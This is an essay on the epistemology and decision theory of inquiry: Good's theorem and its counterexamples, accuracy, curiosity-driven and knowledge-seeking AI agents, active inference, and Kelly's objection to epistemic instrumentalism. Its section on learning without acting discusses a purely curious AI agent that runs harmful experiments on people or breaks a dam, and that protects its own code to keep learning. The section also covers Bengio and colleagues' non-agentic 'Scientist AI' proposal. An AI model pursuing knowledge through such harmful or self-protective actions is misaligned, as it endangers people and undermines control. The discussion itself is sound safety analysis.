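Suppose the woman counting people at the station gets distracted and concludes that more are leaving than entering. Her mistake could be asking herself a question, looking at the entrance, paying attention to who was coming and going, or forming the belief. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues point out that she had already used her attention before she formed the belief, which may have required hardly anything more of her.

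We can check this by changing the case. If she watches the entrance for ten minutes and never reaches a conclusion, she still ruins her count. If a car horn sounds, and she believes that it sounded but goes on counting, she loses nothing. So the judgement itself does not seem to be the problem. Asking is a mistake to the extent that it leads her to look away from the windows. But her main mistake is in what she attends to, because an argument on the pavement could distract her before she had asked herself anything, and a question that she dismissed at once would do little harm.

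Friedman could answer that the counter can't form the belief without watching the entrance, which is incompatible with counting, so she still may not form it. This is true, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the judgement itself. If the only way to a shop is across a private garden, you may not go to the shop, but only because you would be trespassing. Similarly, a belief about the commuters that took no attention would be all right. So we can keep an epistemic criterion for answering a question on the evidence at hand and a pragmatic one for deciding what to attend to.

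This solution relies on the traditional distinction between norms of inquiry and norms of belief. Domínguez also draws this distinction in *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*. Friedman doubts that we can define "epistemic" narrowly enough to exclude norms of inquiry. For example, philosophers usually count norms against closed-mindedness as epistemic, although a closed-minded person can still end up with knowledge. But even if we call both kinds of norm epistemic, we can say that the counter should not have been watching the commuters but judged correctly from what she saw.

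### A duty to take up evidence

People can also go wrong by believing too little. In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion argues that someone who resists easily available evidence breaches an epistemic obligation. Her examples include climate change denial and vaccine scepticism. The philosopher W. K. Clifford held that it is wrong, everywhere and for anyone, to believe something on insufficient evidence. Simion investigates the other half of evidentialism, namely whether it is equally wrong not to believe something when one has sufficient evidence for it and nothing defeats that evidence.

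Simion explains resistance to evidence as a kind of malfunction. Some parts of the body, such as the lungs, can do their job only if they take in the right things. Simion thinks that people who resist evidence similarly fail to take in facts that they are in a position to know and that make a claim more probable. On this account the fault is epistemic. She rejects purely moral explanations, as well as those that appeal only to social expectations, partly because such expectations can be bad.

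If Simion is right, evidence can require a person to believe something whatever their interests, and Friedman's 2018 conclusion is false. The landlord's case supports Simion's view, since he ought to believe that the boiler is leaking whether or not he cares. His case is also a problem for the rule about asking, which implies that he ought not even to ask about the leak if it is junk for him.

The case of vaccine sceptics doesn't separate Simion's view from that of Balcerak Jackson and colleagues in the same way. Most sceptics have asked whether the vaccine is safe, and the answer matters to their health, so the rule about asking doesn't excuse them from answering on the evidence.

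It is less clear how far Simion's duty should extend. The window counter has a huge amount of evidence in front of her, and if she had to take up all of it, she would repeatedly breach the duty just by doing her job. We could say that evidence is not easily available to someone who is busy with something else, but then her goals would help determine what she ought to believe. Or we could limit the duty to evidence that a person has already noticed. The landlord who hears the alarm would then breach the duty, while the counter would not. But a landlord who deliberately stayed away from the building would not breach it either, and he seems at least as bad.

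### What a pointless belief costs

The case against clutter depends on the resources a belief uses. Most of the examples so far involve forming a belief, but storing and retrieving it also use resources.

Storing beliefs is probably only a small burden for people. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues doubt that storage space is scarce, and they note that the philosopher Douven questions whether believing more things is a burden at all. Drucker observes that he never stores most of his beliefs in long-term memory. If he briefly believed something about a stranger's taste in films, he would probably forget it by the evening.

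Retrieval can take a lot of effort even when storage takes none. Suppose a mind holds 1,000 useful facts and searches through them in random order. It finds the one it wants after about 500 tries on average. If we mix in 1,000 useless facts, it needs about 1,000 tries. But if it always searches the useful facts first, it needs only about 500 again, and the useless ones don't slow it down. In Schooler's model of retrieval, the memories least likely to be worth retrieving also come last, although human memory is not a list.

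So an agent can reduce the effort of retrieval by making pointless beliefs harder to reach, without having to avoid or delete them. An agent that is bad at telling which of its memories are useful might still do better to delete some. The woman with the new stove can go on believing that the old burner ran hot, as long as she doesn't think of it every time she cooks. The belief may become useful if the new owner of her old house calls to ask about the stove.

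## What evidence is worth when there is a decision to make

Friedman's notion of junk separates useless questions from the rest, but decision theorists can also calculate how much an answer would help. The value of information is the expected rise in utility from observing something before acting. It depends on what the agent could do, how likely she thinks each outcome is, and how much each outcome matters to her.

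### A mushroom and some tests

Suppose a walker finds a mushroom and has a credence of 0.8 that it is edible. Eating it has a utility of 10 if it is edible and −100 if it is poisonous, and leaving it has a utility of 0. Eating it now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so she should leave it. She should eat it only if her credence is above 100/110, or about 0.91.

Suppose she has a free test that is right 95% of the time, for edible and poisonous mushrooms alike. The probability that the mushroom is edible and the test result is "edible" is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The probability that it is poisonous and the result is "edible" is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. An "edible" result would raise her credence that the mushroom is edible to 0.76 / 0.77, or about 0.99, and she would eat it. After a "poisonous" result, she would leave it. The expected utility of testing first is 0.76 × 10 − 0.01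 × 100 = 6.6. Without the test she would get 0, so the test is worth 6.6.

If the test is right only 60% of the time, an "edible" result raises her credence to about 0.86 and a "poisonous" one lowers it to about 0.73. She leaves the mushroom either way, so the test is worth nothing to her, even though it gives her about 0.02 bits of information on average. A test of this kind is worth something to her only if it is right more than about 71% of the time, and at that accuracy it provides almost 0.09 bits.

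But tests that are worthless alone can be worth something together. Suppose she can run the 60% test three times, with independent errors. Three "edible" results would raise her credence to about 0.93, and she would eat the mushroom. The probability of getting three such results is 0.173 with an edible mushroom and 0.013 with a poisonous one, counting the chance that the mushroom is of that kind, so the series is worth about 0.45. One or two of these tests would be worth nothing. An agent who skipped every observation that could not change her decision by itself would miss this gain.

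### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent maximizes expected utility and updates her credences on whatever she learns. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before she chooses never lowers her expected utility, and raises it only if some result she thinks possible would make her original choice no longer the best one.

The proof is short, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives a convenient way to state it:

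1. If the agent chooses now, she has to pick one act for every possible result. The expected utility of an act is the average of its expected utilities given each result, weighted by the probability of that result. She picks the act with the highest average.
2. If she looks first, she can pick a different act for each result. Her expected utility is then the average of the highest values.
3. For each result, the best act given that result is at least as good as the act she would have picked without looking. So the average of the highest values is at least as great as the highest average.
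4. It is greater if, for some result with a probability above 0, another act is better than her original choice. Otherwise the two are equal.

In symbols, where a stands for an act and e for a result, maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(a|e) ≤ Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a|e).

Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, suggests thinking of evidence as adding an option. The walker could already eat the mushroom or leave it, and the test adds a third option, to eat it only if the result is "edible". If she already had that option, running the test herself would be worth nothing to her. For example, a cook might test the mushrooms and serve her only those that passed, so that she benefits from the cook's test without learning the result.

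Others had this idea before Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) draws attention to an argument that Hosiasson published in 1931. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey had the idea in the 1920s. His note was published much later, as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990).

Ramsey considers an agent who can adjust her acts by small amounts, as a baker can when deciding how much bread to bake. He plots the expected utility of her best act against her credence, and shows that the curve bends upwards everywhere. Evidence might move her credence up or down, and on such a curve the average of the two end points is higher than the starting point. So any relevant evidence is worth something to her. The walker's curve is flat at 0 until her credence reaches 0.91, then rises in a straight line. Weak evidence only moves her along the flat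 part, so it is worth nothing to her. How often weak evidence is worthless therefore depends partly on how finely an agent can adjust her acts.

Under a pragmatic criterion, an agent who meets Good's conditions never has a reason to refuse free evidence. She has a reason to seek evidence only if it could change a decision, alone or combined with other evidence, or if she values information for its own sake, as an agent rewarded for information gain does.

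The theorem is about expectations, so evidence can still do harm on a particular occasion. With probability 0.01, the 95% test will lead the walker to eat a poisonous mushroom she would otherwise have left alone. The expectations also depend on her own credences. If only 10% of such mushrooms were in fact edible, she would average −3.55 by testing and then acting on her mistaken credences, and would do better without the test.

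### Costs, and what looking changes

Gathering evidence usually involves some loss of utility. Pettigrew subtracts this loss from the value of the evidence, so the walker should use the 95% test if the loss is less than 6.6. She should also compare the test with whatever else she could do with the time. Friedman's window counter could learn a lot about the commuters without paying anything, but she would lose her count, so this evidence is not free in the sense that Good's theorem requires.

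Good also assumes that the agent will respond well to what she learns, and Skyrms points out that she must be certain of this in advance. His example is a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. A milder weakness would be for the walker to eat the mushroom after any "edible" result. If she knows that she would do this, the 60% test has an expected utility of 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = −3.2, so she should refuse it even though it is free.

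The evidence itself can be uncertain. The walker might see the test strip in poor light and become only fairly confident of its colour. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to agents who update on uncertain information. Good's theorem also takes the agent's values as fixed, but *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar theorem for agents who can refine their values.

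Learning the answer can change the value of an act. In one of Schwarz's cases, you prefer a crime novel to a biography because you enjoy suspense. You could first read a summary that reveals the villain, but then you would rather read the biography. You can reasonably refuse the summary, even though it is free and would change your choice. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that learning the answer does not change the value of any act in any state of the world.

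Other people may also react to what an agent knows. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of an illness that would cost her 100, and can insure against it for 10. If she takes a free test and the insurer sees the result, she can no longer insure against bad news at that price. She then faces a 10% chance of losing 100 instead of a certain cost of 10, which is worse for anyone averse to financial risk. Even if the result stayed private, an insurer who knew about the test might take her wish for insurance as a sign that she was ill, and raise the price. Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing later from the same acts, but here she can no longer buy insurance for 10 after the test.

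Schwarz describes a case in which someone reacts in advance to whether you will gather evidence. You can take a black box or a white box, and you can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected you not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which has an expected payoff of $1. If you do look, you will become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which by your present credences has an expected payoff of $0.50. Whether it is raining doesn't affect the payoffs. Looking harms you because you also learn that you looked, and this misleads you about the boxes.

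Schwarz's calculation uses causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about. Evidential decision theory ranks them by how strongly they indicate good outcomes, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails for it too. His example is based on Newcomb's problem, in which you can take an opaque box alone or together with a visible $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if a fairly reliable predictor expected you to take it alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking it alone, since doing so is good evidence that the $1,000,000 is there. Suppose you can look inside first. Whatever you saw, you would then take both the box and the $1,000, so agreeing to look is evidence that the box is empty. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends refusing to look.

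### Risk aversion and imprecise credences

Expected utility already allows for some aversion to risk, since losing 100 can be more than ten times as bad as losing 10. Lara Buchak allows for a further kind, in which people give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (Buchak 2010), she argues that looking for more evidence before deciding is sometimes not instrumentally rational, because the possible gains don't make up for the risk of being misled.

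In her later theory, risk-weighted expected utility, we start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. For a cautious walker, the function might be the square of the probability. Suppose the walker's test is right 85% of the time. After an "edible" result, her credence that the mushroom is edible would be about 0.958, and eating it would be worth −100 + 0.958² × 110, or about 0.9, so she would eat it. Before the test, planning to follow the result gives her a 97% chance of avoiding poison and a 68% chance of a good meal, which is worth −100 + 0.97² × 100 + 0.68² × 10, or about −1.3. Leaving the mushroom without testing is worth 0, so she refuses the test. Someone who maximized ordinary expected utility would value the same test at 3.8.

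We could take this as a defence of refusing evidence or as an objection to the theory. The walker refuses the test because she expects her later self to take a risk that she now rejects. The test would do her no harm if she could still stick to her plan to leave the mushroom, so the case against testing depends on her being unable to do that.

Something similar can happen with imprecise credences, when someone's evidence is too thin to support a single probability and she uses a range instead. One cautious rule is to choose the option whose expected value is highest in the worst case. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and she can bet on "yellow or black" or on "yellow or red". By this rule she prefers "yellow or black", which wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix, while "yellow or red" might win with a probability of only 1/3.

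Now she can find out for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, she will switch to "yellow or red", because there might be no black balls. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing "yellow or red" from the start, so she would rather not know. Pettigrew derives such a failure from the preferences that Daniel Ellsberg found in experiments with such urns. As in the cautious walker's case, she would have no reason to avoid the evidence if she could hold herself to her original choice.

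### When accuracy is what counts

Good's theorem gives the walker no reason to use the 60% test, but someone who just wanted to know about the mushroom might still use it. To deal with such cases, Oddie (1997) assigns value to states of belief as well as to practical outcomes in *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*. An experiment that couldn't change what you do has no practical value, but it can still have cognitive value if it could change what you think. In *Epistemic values and the value of learning*, Myrvold (2012) also defends valuing states of belief, apart from any value in accepting a hypothesis. He proves that the expected epistemic value of free learning is never negative, given a requirement of "stability" that he bases on the coherence of an agent's attitudes over time.

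We can measure a credence's accuracy by its squared error, the square of the difference between the credence and the truth value (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The walker has a credence of 0.8 that the mushroom is edible, so her expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If she evaluates any other credence using the same 0.8 probability, its expected error is higher. Pettigrew calls measures with this property strictly proper.

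This property lets us reuse Good's proof, with credences in place of acts. Without the test, the walker has to choose the same credence whatever the result would be, and 0.8 is the best. If she tests, she can choose the best credence for each result, so her expected error can't go up. It goes down if any result would change her credence, as in Ramsey's example, because she can adjust a credence as finely as she likes. The 60% test therefore lowers her expected error from 0.160 to 0.156.

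Both theorems imply that free evidence does no harm in expectation, but they can rank experiments in opposite orders. Suppose the walker has a red dye that stains half of all poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones, and a green dye that stains a quarter of all edible mushrooms and no poisonous ones.

| Test | Worth to the walker | Expected squared error afterwards | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |
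| Right 60% of the time | 0 | 0.156 | 0.02 |
| Green dye | 2 | 0.150 | 0.07 |
| Red dye | 0 | 0.089 | 0.27 |
| Right 95% of the time | 6.6 | 0.043 | 0.49 |

The red dye is much better for accuracy. But if it leaves no stain, her credence rises only to 0.89, just below the 0.91 at which she should eat the mushroom. The green dye usually gives her little information, but one time in five it shows that the mushroom is safe.

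The rankings differ because her decision depends only on whether her credence is above 0.91, while squared error also counts changes that don't cross that threshold. The red dye would be useful to someone whose threshold was 0.85, because she would leave the mushroom without the test but eat it if the dye left no stain. Benjamin Levinstein uses a theorem by Schervish to connect the two standards. Averaging the losses from a credence over many possible decisions gives the kind of accuracy measure that epistemologists use. For example, if the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is proportional to the squared error. So accuracy can stand in for usefulness when an agent doesn't yet know which decisions she will face.

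To compare experiments on different subjects, we also need to decide how much to value accuracy about each one. Pettigrew gives more weight to claims that matter more to him, so a small improvement in his credences about fundamental reality can count for more than a large one about the blades of grass on his neighbour's lawn. Myrvold's theorem holds for many ways of valuing beliefs and doesn't determine which to use. The problem of trivial truths therefore becomes a question of how much weight to give them, which a person's interests may help to answer.

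Risk aversion affects accuracy too. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of risk avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can even be epistemically commendable.

Looking at the evidence can also improve expected accuracy but lower expected utility, if we drop one of the assumptions behind both theorems. Pettigrew discusses Timothy Williamson's example of a clock with one hand and no numbers. The hand points to one of the twelve hours, and the observer can tell its position only to within an hour either way. If it points to 2, she learns that it is at 1, 2 or 3. If she starts with equal credence in every hour, looking improves the expected accuracy of her credences about the time. But suppose she then has to bet on whether the hour is odd or even. With the hand at 2, two of the three remaining hours are odd, so she bets on odd and loses. She loses wherever the hand is,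 whereas without looking she would have had a 50% chance of winning.

The theorems don't apply here because both assume that she will learn which one of a set of mutually exclusive answers is true, and the things she might learn overlap. If she could work out that she gets the evidence "1, 2 or 3" only when the hand is at 2, she would know the exact hour and win the bet. Philosophers disagree about whether someone with such eyesight could reason this way. If she can't, Pettigrew thinks she has to decide how much utility an improvement in accuracy is worth to her before she can tell whether to look.

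## Agents that learn for the sake of learning

The walker in the last section wanted a meal, and her tests were useful only if they helped her get one. An agent could instead have learning as its only goal. It would choose where to go and what to touch by how much it expected to learn. It would still maximize expected utility, but its utility would be knowledge, so it would have no other goal that could make one subject more worth studying than another. Computer scientists have worked out the mathematics of such agents and built simple versions of them.

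### Knowledge as the only goal

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines an agent that tries to explore its whole world as well as possible. Orseau places it halfway between two earlier idealized learners, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction predicts observations by considering every computer program that could have produced the ones so far, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI, designed by Marcus Hutter, uses the same method to predict the results of its actions, and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Unlike AIXI, Orseau's agent doesn't need someone to supply its rewards.

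*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, gives a formula for the goal of an agent that learns for the sake of learning. The agent's utility is −ρ(h), where h is everything it has done and observed, and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the worlds consistent with h. The agent therefore does best when its history rules out as much prior probability as possible. Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds. Behind a red door, the agent would see one thing in four of the worlds and something else in the other four. Behind a blue door, it would see something different in each world. Opening the red door would reduce ρ from 1 to 1/2, and opening the blue door would reduce it to 1/8, so the agent opens the blue door. The formula counts only the utility at a set distance in the future, so the agent would also walk down a long, dull corridor if there were enough to learn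 at the end.

Orseau proves that, for certain ways of weighting the future, the agent eventually does as well as one that knew in advance what each action would reveal. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it can stop exploring too early. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike points out that a knowledge-seeking agent never has to balance exploring against using what it knows.

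Ring and Orseau compare this agent with one that gets utility from predicting its next observation correctly. The easiest way to meet that goal, which also sounds purely epistemic, is to look at something dull. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent set its own inputs. The prediction-seeking agent would have the box show it a predictable sequence, and would then be right every time without observing the world. The knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, since it could learn very little from inputs it had chosen itself. In terms of James's two laws, the prediction-seeking agent avoids error by giving up on truth. Ring and Orseau's reasoning is mostly informal, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to an ideal version that already knows what its actions will reveal.

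### The noisy television

The possible worlds in Ring and Orseau's paper are deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same observations. Any surprise therefore rules out some of the worlds the agent had thought possible, and an agent that seeks surprises also seeks information. This is not true if some events are random.

Suppose a television shows a new picture every second, chosen at random from 1,024 equally likely ones, so each picture carries 10 bits of surprise. A nearby cupboard contains one of four equally likely objects, so opening it would bring only 2 bits. An agent rewarded for surprise would watch the television forever, because the next picture never becomes easier to predict. This is the noisy-television problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it emerged soon after researchers first used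 prediction errors as a reward, in 1991.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, and rewarded them only for errors in their own predictions of what would happen next. Many of the agents learned to play well anyway. With one way of encoding the screen, they scored more than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the game goes on. Losing brings back the familiar full wall, so a curious agent has a reason to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to put new things where they want players to go. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random ones.

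Burda and colleagues then used a maze of nine rooms with a reward for reaching the last room. Agents with only that reward never found the room, but agents that were also rewarded for prediction errors typically learned to reach it every time. When the maze also had a television, and the agents had an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically. Some agents still learned to reach the last room consistently after enough training. But these agents had a goal besides curiosity, and a purely curious agent would not have had that reason to leave the television.

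### Surprise and information gain

Information gain subtracts the surprise that would remain even if the agent knew exactly what kind of world it was in:

information gain = H(observation) − average H(observation | world)

This is the mutual information between the next observation and the world. For the television it is 10 − 10 = 0 bits, provided the agent knows the pictures are random. For the cupboard it is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, so the agent opens the cupboard.

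Most observations are partly noise and partly information. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time. The agent's probability of heads is 0.7, so the next toss has an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the agent knew which coin it had, the entropy would be 1 bit for the fair coin and 0.47 for the other, or about 0.73 on average. The toss therefore gives, on average, about 0.15 bits of information about the coin. After many tosses the agent will be almost certain which coin it has, and the expected information gain from another toss will be close to 0, although the outcome will still be uncertain.

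*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that maximizes this quantity. The paper shows that the agent does not treat noise as information and learns its true environment well enough to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

No computer could run this agent exactly, because it considers every computable world. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that if the agent plans only a finite distance ahead, a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal action. But nobody could tell in general when the guesses had settled.

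A more practical method, also from 1991, is to reward an agent for reducing its prediction errors. The agent is making progress if its errors about a lock fall from 8 to 5 to 3, but not if its errors about a noisy television stay at 10, in which case it should do something else. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new version of this method but still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

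An agent can't easily tell what is random from what it has not yet learned to predict. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or missing information can make an orderly process look like noise. When an agent tries to predict an encrypted broadcast, its errors might stay as high for years as they would for static. If it studied only what it was getting better at predicting, it would give up on both and miss whatever it could have learned by breaking the code.

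Rewarding information gain also doesn't stop the agent from pursuing trivial truths. The numbers in a telephone directory stay the same, so the agent could still gain more bits from learning one of them than from a law of nature. The agent would ignore live static, but it would have a reason to memorize a recording of static, because the recording doesn't change. It might also spend its time measuring the distances between grains of sand.

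### People who pay for useless news

People, too, sometimes want information that cannot help them. *When knowledge hurts* describes an experiment with a coin-flip lottery whose result was already fixed. Participants could learn the result immediately if they accepted some pain, although they could do nothing with the news. They wanted it less when the pain was stronger, but they still accepted high pain in nearly half of the trials. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* reports that participants in related experiments gave up part of their winnings, paid small amounts of money or made a physical effort for such news.

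If only the prizes count, the value of information was zero in every trial. But the participants weren't simply seeking bits either. They were more willing to accept pain for the information when the expected prize was larger or the two possible prizes were further apart, even though the result of a fair coin flip provides 1 bit whatever the prizes are.

One possible explanation is that waiting was unpleasant and the news ended it. The participants' questionnaire answers gave this some tentative support, because anxiety seemed to predict information-seeking, particularly when the pain was mild. If this explanation is right, the news was useful because it made people feel better. The evidence therefore shows that people will accept pain for information that can't affect what they win, but not that they value truth apart from everything else they want.

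### Adding goals to curiosity

Active inference, a theory of perception and behaviour, gives an action credit both for what the agent expects to learn and for how well the expected results match what it wants. In simplified form, the score of an action a is:

score(a) = expected information gain + Σₒ Q(o|a) log₂ P(o)

The first part is the epistemic term and the second is the pragmatic term. In the second, Q(o|a) is the agent's probability that a will lead to the observation o, and P(o) represents how much the agent wants o. The theory treats wants as a kind of expectation, so an animal that wants berries has a model in which finding berries is likely, and it acts to make the model come true. The usual version reverses the signs, and the result is called "expected free energy", which the agent tries to minimize.

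Suppose P is 0.9 for finding berries and 0.1 for finding none. A familiar bush has berries on a random 60% of visits, so the animal learns nothing by going there, and the score is 0.6 × (−0.15) + 0.4 × (−3.32), or about −1.42. A new bush is equally likely to have berries always or never. Its pragmatic term is lower, at −1.74, but one visit would show which kind it is, and that 1 bit of information raises its score to −0.74. So the animal tries the new bush, then stays with it if it has berries and returns to the familiar one if it doesn't.

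The epistemic term is only a rough substitute for the value of information. On its last visit to any bush, the animal would do better to go to the familiar one, which is more likely to have berries, but the new bush would still get its 1 bit of credit. If the familiar bush had berries on 90% of visits, it would score −0.47, and an animal that looked only one visit ahead would never try the new one. Over 100 visits, though, the animal could expect berries on 90 by staying with the familiar bush and on about 95 by trying the new bush first.

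*Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) tested the two terms separately and together. The agent was a simulated bacterium that could sense only whether it was facing towards or away from a chemical source. At each step it could run forward or tumble, which turned it in a random direction. Its goal was to face the source, but it first had to learn how each action affected what it sensed. Some agents chose their actions by both terms, some by the pragmatic term alone, some by the epistemic term alone and some at random. Tschantz and colleagues trained 300 models for each combination of strategy and training length.

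They then tested how well the models could guide a bacterium to the source from 400 units away. An agent that chose actions only to gain information would have had no reason to go there, so in this test all the agents chose their actions by both terms, using the models they had learned earlier. The test therefore compared the models rather than the agents' original strategies.

| Strategy while learning | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy about the agent's own choices | Models that failed after 4,000 steps |
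|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | Third | Second | None |
| Pragmatic term only | Lowest | Highest | 36% |
| Epistemic term only | Joint highest | Lowest | None |
| Random | Joint highest | Third | None |

A model failed if it could not bring the bacterium even 50 units closer to the source. In one failure that Tschantz and colleagues examined, the agent had come to believe that tumbling was better than running even when it already faced the source. So it kept tumbling, and never collected the evidence that would have corrected it. More training, up to 10,000 steps, didn't change the results. When they gave a faulty model to an agent that used both terms, it tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had little left to learn from tumbling. Then it tried running and found that it was better.

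The agents that used both terms learned to reach the source in fewer steps than the others. They spent much of their training running towards it, so they learned a lot about doing that and less about everything else. The agents that sought only information also learned working models, but needed more steps because they studied useful and useless actions alike. Their models were no more accurate overall than those of the random agents, probably because there was so little to explore. In a larger simulated world, they did considerably better than the random agents.

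This is good evidence that an agent can fail if it chooses what to investigate based only on its present goals, and that it may not need an accurate model of everything to succeed. But the simulation was very simple, and Tschantz and colleagues decided in advance what the bacterium would represent, leaving out its position and any map of the chemical. They conclude that the models worked partly *because* they misrepresented the world. This is less surprising given that active inference represents what an agent wants as what it expects, so a bacterium that wants to face the source counts as having a false belief about how often it will.

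### Learning without acting

A purely epistemic agent in the real world would have to act to learn, and its utility would not count any harm it did. If it didn't know what would happen to a valley when a dam broke, breaking the dam would be an informative experiment. *Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) raises the possibility that an agent of this kind would run harmful experiments on people. It would have some reason to be careful with things it was still studying, but would lose that reason once it had learned enough about them.

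A knowledge-seeking agent would be more careful with itself. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids traps it could not escape, and Ring and Orseau expect such an agent to protect its own code so that it can keep learning. But an agent can avoid a trap only if it has some idea of where the trap is. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, in sufficiently difficult environments, exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates any agent that is guaranteed to act optimally in the long run. Children face a similar problem, and the paper suggests that parents deal with it by keeping children's surroundings safe enough that a child exploring them might break an arm but not her neck.

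Another response is to build something that learns but doesn't act. Özkural describes a question-answering machine whose only goal is to give correct answers, such as a program that tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose something much more ambitious, a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and answers questions about it but pursues no goals in the world. Their main reason is that nobody yet knows how to set an AI agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour. They hope researchers could use the system, among other things, to help build more capable AI safely.

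They suggest several ways to stop such a system from becoming an agent. One is to train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, so that it gains nothing by influencing events. Another is to ask it only counterfactual questions. A prediction that a bank will fail, for example, may come true because depositors read it and withdraw their money. The system could instead predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so that publishing the prediction could not make it come true.

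But a scientist also has to decide which experiments to do, and that choice is itself an act. In the proposal, the system would rank possible experiments by information gain, and people would carry them out. If people always carried out the top-ranked experiment, they and the system together would behave much like Orseau's agent, and might break the dam.

Bengio and colleagues could reply that estimating how informative an experiment would be is different from wanting its result. If training never rewards the system for what people do with its rankings, it gives the system no incentive to exaggerate an experiment's value to get it done. People can also refuse, and the proposal includes a guardrail against harmful experiments. This is a good answer to the worry that the machine would pursue goals of its own. But people would have to choose from the list by their own interests, because a ranking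 by informativeness alone might favor trivial facts, such as those in a telephone directory.

Before it produced a list, the machine would also have to choose which theories to spend computing time on, because it couldn't work out the consequences of every one. That choice would affect which experiments people heard about, even if the machine had no preference among the experiments.

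## Whether evidence binds us only because accuracy is useful

Nearly everyone agrees that people should usually believe what their evidence supports, but it is harder to say why. Epistemic instrumentalism holds that norms of evidence have authority because following them serves our ends. On this view, accurate beliefs help people get what they want, and following the evidence is the best way to get accurate beliefs. If this view is right, we should judge beliefs by the evidence only because doing so is useful, and the epistemic criterion for belief depends on a pragmatic one.

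Instrumentalists disagree about which ends can give someone a reason to believe something. Some appeal only to cognitive ends, usually having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. On this version, someone has a reason to trust a train timetable because she wants to know when the train leaves. Others allow any end, so wanting to get to work can also give her a reason to trust it. But if she is neither curious about the train nor planning to catch it, neither version seems to give her a reason to believe what the timetable says.

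Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, explains that instrumentalism is still attractive because it doesn't require mysterious facts about what we ought to believe. It appeals only to the usefulness of following the evidence, which scientists can study. This usefulness would also explain why people learned to care about evidence.

### Kelly's argument

The philosopher Thomas Kelly published the best-known objection in 2003. A seminar handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), lists some of his examples. Kelly has no goal that depends on whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, whether the politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child, or whether a certain street in Bakersfield, California, is one-way. There are also films he hasn't seen whose endings he would rather not know. In outline, he argues as follows:

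1. If instrumentalism is true, a person has a reason to believe what her evidence supports only if doing so would serve one of her goals.
2. For many claims, believing what the evidence supports would serve none of her goals, and might even frustrate one.
3. She can still have a reason to believe such a claim. If someone reliable tells her how a film ends, for example, she has a reason to believe that it ends that way.
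4. So some reasons of evidence don't depend on goals, and instrumentalism is false.

Philosophers call this the too-few-reasons objection, because instrumentalism seems to supply fewer reasons for belief than people actually have.

Charles Côté-Bouchard gives a television version of one of Kelly's cases. Max missed the finale of his favourite series and plans to watch the rerun after work. Until then, he badly wants not to know whether a certain character dies. In the morning, a colleague who assumes Max has seen the show shouts that he had told Max the character would die. We can add that this colleague has never misled Max.

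Max had a good practical reason to avoid his colleagues all morning, but he has already heard the shout. The question now is what he should believe given that evidence, rather than which evidence he should seek. Believing his colleague frustrates one of his goals, yet he still seems to have an excellent reason to do so.

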